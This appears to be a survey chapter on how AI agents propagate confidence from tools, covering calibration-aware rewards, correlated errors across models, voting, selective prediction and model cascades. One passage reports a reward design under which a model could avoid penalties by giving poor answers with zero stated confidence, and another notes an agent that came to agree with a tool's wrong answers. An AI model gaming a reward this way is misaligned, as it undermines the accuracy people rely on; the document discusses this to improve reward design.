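Probabilities alone helped much less than a summary of the sender's evidence in at most 128 tokens. This makes sense because two candidates at 50% each can rest on different evidence, and the receiver needs to know that evidence to judge how a new fact affects each candidate. The full version did best, but it needs access to the sender's activations, which commercial models don't provide. Any language model can write the text summary, which came within 2 percentage points of the full version on every set of questions. None of these runs passed on an answer without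 probabilities or evidence, so the table does not show how much the probabilities themselves helped.

Shi and colleagues also compared LProp with UProp and three other methods, on four sets of questions and two models. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it reached 0.796, against 0.704 for the next best method and 0.558 for UProp. It also used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average, because it does not sample extra runs. However, LProp had an advantage in this comparison, because its networks were trained on hundreds or thousands of similar labelled questions, whereas UProp needs no labels. LProp can only recover answers that the sender listed as candidates. On open questions it keeps some probability for "other", but it can't turn "other" into a specific answer such as magnesium deficiency, even if later evidence points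 to it.

### How a tool call changes the caller's confidence

An agent that has used a tool often has to tell a user or another agent how confident it is. The kind of tool seems to affect that confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward.) The table gives the average confidence, in percent, on only the questions that all three versions got wrong, where well-judged confidence would be low.

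| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often crashes, which signals a problem, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then assume that because it found text, it found the answer. This fits the trials in which agents noticed explicit failures far more often than silent ones. But the search questions were trivia and the code questions were mathematics, so the subject could explain part of the difference.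 Even with code, the model was almost 90% confident when it was wrong.

Some rise in confidence after a search is justified, since the model's accuracy on Natural Questions went from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training with it. But its confidence was far too high to begin with, and it rose even on questions where the search hadn't helped.

Their remedy is to train the agent with a reward that depends on its stated confidence q as well as on its answer. A right answer earns

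1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²),

and a wrong one costs β₂ × q². Whether this rewards honesty depends on the two weights. If the agent's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

With equal weights, q = p, so the agent does best by stating its true probability. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent that was right 70% of the time would do best by stating 54%.

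The reward also separates right from wrong answers, since a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. An earlier design, which subtracted the full Brier penalty from a reward of 1 for a right answer, did not. Under that design, right and wrong answers both earned 0 when given with zero confidence, so an agent could avoid all penalties by giving poor answers and reporting no confidence in them. When Xuan and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-3B, the model's calibration error on Natural Questions was only 0.091, but its accuracy was 22.3%, about half that of a model trained for accuracy alone.

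With the new reward, the same model's calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.303, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 45.5%. On questions from a different collection, the error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with the AUROC on Natural Questions rising from 0.600 to 0.699. The method also helped with code, though on the 2024 AIME problems the error fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and an error of 0.3 is still too large for another model to rely on the agent's stated confidence without correcting it.

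## How much does agreement between models prove?

In the two-answer example above, the caller gave A a 70% chance, a tool that is right 90% of the time also returned A, and the caller's confidence rose to 95%. That figure assumes that the two make errors independently, so both are wrong on 3% of questions (0.3 × 0.1). Suppose both are wrong on 7% instead. Then both are right on 67%, they agree on 74%, and an answer they agree on is right 67/74, or 91%, of the time, hardly better than the tool's 90% alone. How much agreement should raise the caller's confidence depends on *error correlation*, the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.

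### Votes and effective votes

The usual argument for asking several models is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose each model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. With three models, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. With nine models, the majority is right 90% of the time. Voting helps because most of the models are rarely wrong on the same question when their errors are independent. If each model were right less than half the time, extra votes would make the result worse.

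Now suppose the errors are correlated. Let n be the number of models, p the accuracy of each, X̄ the share of them that are right on a given question, and ρ the average correlation between two models' results, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The variance of the vote share, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, is

Var(X̄) = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

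With independent models, ρ is zero and the second factor disappears. *Odds Law* (2026) finds the number of independent models that would give the same variance, which is the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. Ninety are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 2.

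The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but doesn't determine the vote's accuracy. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and each pair is wrong together on 12. The correlation is (0.12 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5 for every pair. If all three are wrong on the same 12 questions, the majority is wrong on 12. But if all three are wrong together on only 4, each pair is also wrong together on 8 questions that the third gets right, and the majority is wrong on 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. The vote is then less accurate than any single model, although the correlations are unchanged.

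How much agreement proves depends on whether something the models share makes most of them wrong. Suppose each model is right on 90% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority vote among enough models will get almost every photograph right, even though the blur correlates their errors. If each is right on only 20% of blurred photographs, adding models makes the vote wrong about those more consistently.

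### Measured correlations

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models labeled whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

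All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other pairs, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was a useful sign that an answer was right, but unanimous answers were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent. Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation between the models' errors. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with a narrow majority of people may have a defensible reading, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

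A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. Adding a new family of models helped much more than adding a new prompt for the same models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) similarly reports that, in competition mathematics, giving each of a model's attempts a different reasoning strategy did not produce the hoped-for gain from voting.

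In the largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

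Shared origins explained part of this. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6. On the first, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models did. Choosing two excellent models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

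However, comparing shared errors with random choice can overstate how much the models have in common. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, even unrelated models will tend to choose it. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figure, especially for accurate models, because two models that both give the true answer then count as sharing an error. The cause of a shared error hardly matters for the caller, since a plausible wrong option misleads both it and its tool.

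### What the measures measure

Researchers use "correlation" for several quantities, so their figures aren't comparable. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) uses Yule's Q, a statistic calculated from how often both models are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) take the questions that at least one of two models got wrong and count how often both gave the same wrong answer.

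Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions. Each is wrong on 20, both are wrong on 12, and on 9 of those 12 they choose the same wrong option. The measures give four different numbers for the same pair.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 9 / 12 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong results (Kohli) | (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 | 0.50 |
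| Yule's Q (*Which Models Work Well Together?*) | (72 × 12 − 8 × 8) / (72 × 12 + 8 × 8) | 0.86 |
| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou) | 9 / 28 | 0.32 |

Only the second measure belongs in the formula for effective votes. The first leaves out how often the models fail together, so two models that shared a single error in a thousand questions could score 1. On yes-or-no questions it is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer. The second and third leave out which wrong answer the models gave. The fourth includes both how often the models fail together and which wrong answers they give, and Tieman and Markou also correct it for the agreement expected by chance.

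Forecasts need another measure, because a probability is seldom right or wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about 568 events, and subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast. These signed errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But two forecasters who put 50% on everything would have a correlation of 1, because both errors would be −0.5 whenever the event happened and +0.5 whenever it didn't. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events nobody could foresee, so the figure doesn't mean these models share more mistakes than Kohli's.

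### The vote and the best single model

In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al.) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability answered most alike. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

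A caller with no track record for any of the 15 models would do better to take the majority vote than to pick a model at random. The models averaged 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for a caller who already knows which model is best.

They also point out that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and infer that the group "knows" answers that the vote misses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with four options per question, 15 models choosing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

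The pattern holds for smaller groups too. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tried every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models on three sets of questions. The majority vote beat the group's best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of the groups. These rates somewhat understate how often the vote wins, because the best member was picked using the same questions that scored the vote. Picking it on half of the questions and scoring the vote on the other half raised the rates to 16%, 13% and 3%. They stay low mainly because two weaker models outvoted a correct strong one about three times as often as they rescued it from an error.

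Any method that ends by choosing one of the models' answers, whether by vote or by sending each question to a chosen model, must fail when all the models are wrong. If they are all wrong on the same share β of the questions, the method's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured β for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems with open answers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, so β was 5.2%, more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

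How often models fail together depends on the form of the question. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model missed. When 79 of those questions appeared without their options, there were 10 that every model missed. A weak model can sometimes guess the right option, which makes the group look more varied than it would on open questions. Tools usually have to answer open questions, so a caller should expect more shared failures than multiple-choice results suggest.

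### Choosing models that fail differently

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. But when errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more to the group than a near-copy of a model already in it. In a forecasting example from *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to weight 15 models gave more weight to those whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

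Diversity is easy to mismeasure, however. One common score is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. In Donghwan Kim's tests, this score closely tracked the models' average error rate, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.99, so choosing the group with the highest score would mostly mean choosing weak models. Kim advises measuring accuracy first and looking for different failures only among models of similar ability.

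Chen's results support this. Three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Repeated answers from the single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from different models. On a second set of questions, where the different models were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

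*Which Models Work Well Together?* describes a rule for choosing teams of models. The rule adds two bonuses to the models' average accuracy, one for failing on different questions and one for spreading probability differently over the answer options. Teams of three chosen this way from 11 small models averaged 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for teams chosen on accuracy alone.

Tieman and Markou's method compares models without needing marked answers. They collected replies by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies of two models together, much as a zip program would. If two replies shrink more together than separately, they share patterns. They then shuffled the characters in each reply to estimate how much of the extra shrinkage came from reply length and the mix of characters, and subtracted that amount. Models whose replies still had little in common tended to share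 fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen because their replies had little in common gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The chosen groups also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three members agreed.

These gains are about one point in accuracy, so choosing varied models is worthwhile when it has no drawbacks, but it won't make the models in a panel nearly independent. A caller that already has several models from one family can at least avoid treating their answers as independent evidence. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes letting each family vote internally and then cast one vote. This helps when family sizes are unequal and each family is usually right, but it can lose information if the largest family contains the best models.

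### The limit on catching errors by comparison

A calling model often has just two answers to compare, its own and the tool's. Suppose the question is whether a leaf has blight, yes or no. If exactly one of the two models is wrong, their answers differ and a comparison reveals the problem. If both are wrong, they must give the same answer, because there is only one wrong answer, and the comparison reveals nothing. So, among the cases with at least one error,

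share caught = P(exactly one is wrong) / P(at least one is wrong).

The formula comes from *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026), which studies a fault in an image that a tool and a language model both used.

Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, and comparing their answers catches an error only when exactly one is wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 16% + 16% = 32%, and at least one is wrong in 36%. Comparison then catches 32/36, or 89%, of the cases with an error. If each model is still wrong 20% of the time but both are wrong together in 12% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 8% + 8% = 16% and at least one in 28%, so comparison catches 16/28, or 57%.

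The 57% includes cases in which the tool was right and the caller was wrong. If the caller would otherwise have accepted the tool's answer, the tool's errors matter more. The tool makes 20 errors in 100 cases and the caller shares 12 of them, so comparing their answers exposes the other 8, or 40%. If their errors were independent, it would expose 80%.

Each model in the example is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 68% of cases and are both right in 64%, so an agreed answer is right 94% of the time. With the shared errors, they agree in 84% of cases and are both right in 72%, so an agreed answer is right 86% of the time. Agreement then raises the caller's confidence by only 6 points over what it could have had from either model alone.

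*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied a closely related question in 15 open models, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to judge whether a claim was true. Disagreement between two models exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

### A tool from the same family, or with the same inputs

If the calling model consults another copy of itself as a sub-agent, the two will probably make many of the same errors. Chen found correlations of 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for different models. If these held for yes-or-no questions with 20% error rates, the chance that both answers are wrong would be 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Of the cases where at least one answer is wrong, comparing the answers would then catch 28% with a copy and 63% with a different model.

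A different model from the same family probably falls between these. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel, the gap was much smaller, about 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unknown quantities, found no clear difference.

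A fall in correlation can do little to reduce shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models across families instead of within them, the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap comes from the models' separate error rates, since two models that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong in 4% of cases even if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.36, two such models are both wrong in 9.8% of cases, and replacing one with a model that is wrong 10% of the time cuts this to 6.3%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than a less similar one, provided its errors aren't also more correlated with the caller's.

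Sharing an input can matter as much as sharing a family. Suppose the calling model looks at the gardener's photograph itself. Although its network is very different from the leaf classifier's, both may diagnose early blight if the scratched lens hides the yellowing between the veins. In Paul and colleagues' tests of a faulty shared image, comparing the same models could catch 57% of the faulty cases under one order of processing the image and 29% under another.

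The overlap is harder to see when the calling model writes the input. If it describes the leaf in words and leaves out the yellowing, a second language model that reads only the description will make the same mistake however it was trained. Agreement is also weak evidence if the caller answers after reading the tool's reply. Wang and Vemuri's agent ended up agreeing with the graph network on almost every paper, including the ones the network got wrong. A caller that uses agreement as evidence should record its own answer before calling the tool.

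### What disagreement can still reveal

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and if the models have equal error rates on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be wrong. But disagreement does show which answers are worth checking. In Kohli's panel, the majority was wrong on 37% of the pairs where the models disagreed and 9% of the pairs where they agreed.

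Comparing more detailed answers catches more errors. The limit in Paul and colleagues' formula applies only to comparing two bare yes-or-no labels. With several possible diagnoses, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. In the four-option example, both models were wrong on 12 questions but chose different wrong options on 3 of them, so comparing their answers would catch 19 of the 28 faulty cases (68%) instead of 16. The caller can get the same benefit by asking which disease the leaf has instead of whether it has blight.

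A caller can also find some shared errors by asking a question in two opposite ways. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of them true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and the caller can tell this without knowing the answer. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' text answers had accepted, depending on the set of questions. The check misses shared errors when each model's answers are consistent, as when both models say 61 is greater and deny that it is less.

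To catch an error like that, the caller needs evidence that doesn't share the same weakness. A second photograph taken with a clean lens could end the models' agreement on early blight. A laboratory measurement of the leaf's magnesium could do so even if no photograph shows the problem.

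## When should the caller accept, ask a stronger model or decline?

Given the probability that a tool's answer is right, the caller can accept the answer, put the question to a stronger model, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on both that probability and the downsides of each option.

### A threshold from costs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of declining. Answering costs (1 − p) × L on average, so the system should answer when this is less than d, which means when

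p > 1 − d/L.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, so the system should answer when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.8. Values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a tool's score only has to show which side of the threshold p is on.

Asking a stronger model fits the same scheme, except that its cost includes the stronger model's own mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, and the stronger model costs 5 per question and is right 95% of the time. Asking it then costs 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 on average. Accepting the tool's answer costs 100 × (1 − p), which is below 10 only if p is above 90%. In general, if the stronger model costs s and is right with probability q, the caller should accept when

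p > q − s/L.

The threshold falls to 70% if an error costs only 20 and rises to 94.5% if it costs 1,000. It can't exceed 95% however high the stakes, because the stronger model is at most 95% reliable. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity and that a system needs a way to adjust it as the stakes change.

The threshold also assumes that the tool's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is ten points too high. The caller then accepts answers reported at 90% to 100%, though only 80% to 90% of them are right. The expected loss from accepting one of these answers is between 10 and 20, or 15 on average if they are evenly spread, compared with 10 for asking. If 30 of every 100 answers fall in this range, the caller loses an extra 30 × 5 = 150, as much as from one and a half errors. If the confidence were twenty points too high, the range would be twice as wide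 and the average extra loss per answer twice as large, so the total extra loss would be about four times as great.

Sometimes a model overstates its confidence for only some labels. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if the leaf classifier overstates its confidence by five points for early blight but not for other diseases, the caller should accept early blight only above 95% and the others above 90%.

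### Setting a threshold from labelled answers

Sometimes nobody can sensibly quantify the consequences of each choice. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, and starts instead from an error rate that the user is willing to accept. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and declines otherwise. Its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered.

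The three classifiers that labelled ten leaves, each getting seven right, have very different curves. Classifier A gave every label 70%, so it can only decline at random, and its risk stays at 30% on average. Classifier B gave its top score to five labels, all correct, so it has no errors at 50% coverage. Classifier C was badly calibrated, but it scored all seven correct labels above the three wrong ones, so it has no errors up to 70% coverage, the best possible with seven correct labels. Rabanser measures how far a real classifier falls short of this ideal curve and traces the gap to five sources of error, including poor ranking.

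A threshold that looks good on a small sample may simply have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this. It sorts labelled examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If n examples pass and k of them are wrong, it finds the error rate b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. The true rate is therefore below b, except with probability δ. If b is under the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold, which lets more answers through. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

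For a single threshold and δ = 0.05, 300 accepted answers with no errors guarantee an error rate below 1%. If three of the 300 are wrong, the bound rises to about 2.6%. The search tries several thresholds, so the procedure divides δ among them, and each must pass a stricter test.

The table shows some of the results with δ = 0.001. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 categories.

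| Photographs | Target error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet | 25% | 24.5% | 96.1% |

The procedure met its guarantee in every row, but the ImageNet classifier had to decline about half of the photographs to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The guarantee holds only for new photographs from the same source as the labelled ones, so it can fail under distribution shift.

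### Learning where the second model is right

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed penalty, but the value of asking another model depends on how accurate that model is on the question. *Learning to defer* takes this into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag use a sample of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier that can either predict a label or pass the case to the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats "defer" as one more label, with a fixed penalty for asking and a further penalty if the expert is wrong.

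The next table applies this to three photographs. The costs are the same as before, and declining and asking the gardener for a better picture costs 30.

| Photograph | Tool is right | Stronger model is right | Cost of accepting | Cost of asking | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, common disease | 95% | 97% | **5** | 8 | 30 |
| Sharp, rare disease | 60% | 95% | 40 | **10** | 30 |
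| Badly blurred | 60% | 62% | 40 | 43 | **30** |

The tool is equally likely to be right about the rare disease and the blurred photograph, so a rule based only on its confidence must treat them the same way. But the stronger model can identify the rare disease, while neither model can interpret the blurred photograph.

For a choice between two models, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to pass on a question x when

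η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

Here η₁(x) and η₂(x) are the two models' chances of being right on that question, and c is the price of asking divided by the cost of an error, 0.05 in this example. If the second model is always right, η₂(x) is 1 and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

The 95% in the first example therefore has to be the stronger model's accuracy on the questions the caller passes on. If that accuracy is only 70%, asking costs 5 + 30 = 35, and the threshold for accepting the tool's answer falls from 90% to 65%. A caller that relied on a published figure of 95%, measured on all questions, would ask for many second opinions that weren't worth having.

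### How a cascade works

In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers first and doubtful cases go to a stronger one. *Routing* instead picks one model for each question before any model has answered. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade of commercial language models. One of its tasks was to decide from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving.

GPT-J, a small and very cheap model, answered first. A still smaller model, DistilBERT, read the headline and the answer and scored the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade returned GPT-J's answer. Otherwise a second cheap model, J1-L, answered, and the cascade returned its answer if that answer scored above 0.37. The remaining headlines went to GPT-4.

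Chen and colleagues' software chose the three models and both thresholds by searching for the highest accuracy on labelled headlines within a budget. The second threshold is probably so much lower because rejecting J1-L's answer meant paying for GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheap models were right on some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. GPT-J, for example, was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of headlines. Across three tasks, cascades matched the best single model's accuracy and cost 59% to 98% less. These figures use March 2023 prices, when the gap between cheap and expensive models was unusually large.

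The cost of a cascade includes every model it calls. If the cheap model costs 1 per question, the strong one costs 5, and a share D of questions goes on to the strong model, the average cost is 1 + 5D, which is below 5 only if D is less than 80%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade is not automatically cheaper than calling the stronger model directly.

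The same paper notes that the checker, which decides whether to accept an answer, can also raise accuracy. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and a perfect checker sends the second model only the questions the first got wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model answers half of those questions correctly, and the cascade is right 75% of the time. Correlated errors reduce the gain. With an error correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong on 37.5% of questions, so the cascade is right only 62.5% of the time, even with a perfect checker.

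A real checker accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Suppose the cheap model is right on 80 of 100 questions and the strong one on 90. The checker sends 30 questions to the strong model, which gets 21 of them right, while the cheap model had 12 right. The cascade keeps the cheap model's other 68 correct answers and adds the strong model's 21. Its accuracy is 89%, compared with 90% for the strong model alone, and its average cost is 2.5 instead of 5.

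### When the first model's confidence is enough

Many cascades pass a question on whenever the first model's confidence is low, without considering whether the second model is likely to be right. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as considering both models, as long as ranking questions by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds, for example, when the second model has the same error rate on every question. In practice, confidence also works well when both models are generalists.

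A rule based on the first model's confidence works badly when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model was a general image classifier, and the second had trained on every available photograph of dogs but only 2% or 4% of the other photographs. The rule sent the specialist many photographs that the first model was unsure about but that had no dog in them, and the specialist was likely to do worse on these.

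Noisy labels cause a different problem. When Jitkrittum and colleagues assigned random labels to the training photographs in some categories, neither model could do better than chance on those categories. The first model had low confidence on these photographs, so the cascade kept sending them to the second model, which could only guess. Confidence also did worse under distribution shift, where some categories were rare in training but common in the test, and the larger model handled them better than the smaller one.

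The remedy was a small network that reads the first model's probabilities and predicts the difference in correctness between the two models. Its target is 1 when only the second model is right, −1 when only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. It did better than confidence in all three settings, and it doesn't need to run the second model to make its prediction. But its training requires labelled questions that both models have answered, and it can overfit. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other photographs, its advantage became harder to predict, and the network did well on its training data but not on new photographs.

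The specialist case matters most for a calling model, since many tool models are specialists. A language model that is unsure about a spotted leaf may benefit from calling the leaf classifier, but if it is equally unsure about a discoloured fence post, the classifier will still return a leaf disease.

### Confidence in long answers

A confidence threshold is harder to set for a language model's text answer than for a classifier's prediction, because each of the answer's many tokens has its own probability. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested the obvious ways to combine these probabilities. Adding up the log-probabilities made the cascade defer to the stronger model on too many long answers, good or bad. Averaging them overcorrected, making it defer on too many short ones.

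Length is still relevant, since the small model's longest translations often repeated themselves and did need a better model. But both methods can miss a single doubtful word. Suppose an answer about the leaf has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 and the disease name 0.5. The geometric mean is about 0.96, even though the disease name is the only word that matters. The lowest token probability, 0.5, would reveal the problem.

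Gupta and colleagues found that the lowest token probability in an answer caught repetition and garbled words, while other quantiles worked better on other tasks. They therefore trained a small network on a range of quantiles to predict when the larger model would be right and the smaller one wrong. They measured each rule by its average answer quality over all deferral rates, compared with passing questions to the larger model at random. On trivia questions, the summed log-probability did 13% worse than random, the average log-probability 4% better and the trained network 15% better. On French-to-English translation, the sum did 3% better than random and the average 1% worse, so neither is a safe default. The models were small ones from the FLAN-T5 family, but a single doubtful word is even easier to miss in longer answers from newer models.

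### Costs and accuracies since 2024

Cascades and routers still save money, though less than in *FrugalGPT*'s best case. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a classifier used a small mathematics model's activations to estimate its chance of success before it answered. Sending problems with low estimates to a larger model matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its system can start with any model, skip models, and reconsider after each answer. At each step it estimates the quality q and the cost c of every option and picks the one with the highest q − λc, where λ depends on the budget. This improved performance by up to 8% on a set of routing tasks and 14% on a set of software repairs. The paper found that the quality estimates mattered most. Routing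 needs good estimates before the model answers, and cascading needs them afterwards.

Extending a cascade beyond two models adds very little accuracy. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared cascades built from eight models on five sets of questions, using nine confidence scores. The best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

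Bouchard's explanation is that a score may measure how hard the question is for every model. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two models' accuracies. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the first model's score for telling its own right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ the AUROC of the same score for telling the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over all rates of passing questions on, the gain over choosing them at random is

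π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

A cascade designer can't estimate the gain from A₁ alone. Suppose the models are right 70% and 90% of the time and A₁ is 0.8. If A₂ is 0.6, the gain is 0.063 − 0.009, or 5.4 points. If A₂ is 0.9, the gain is only 2.7 points, because the score mostly picks out questions that the second model will also get wrong.

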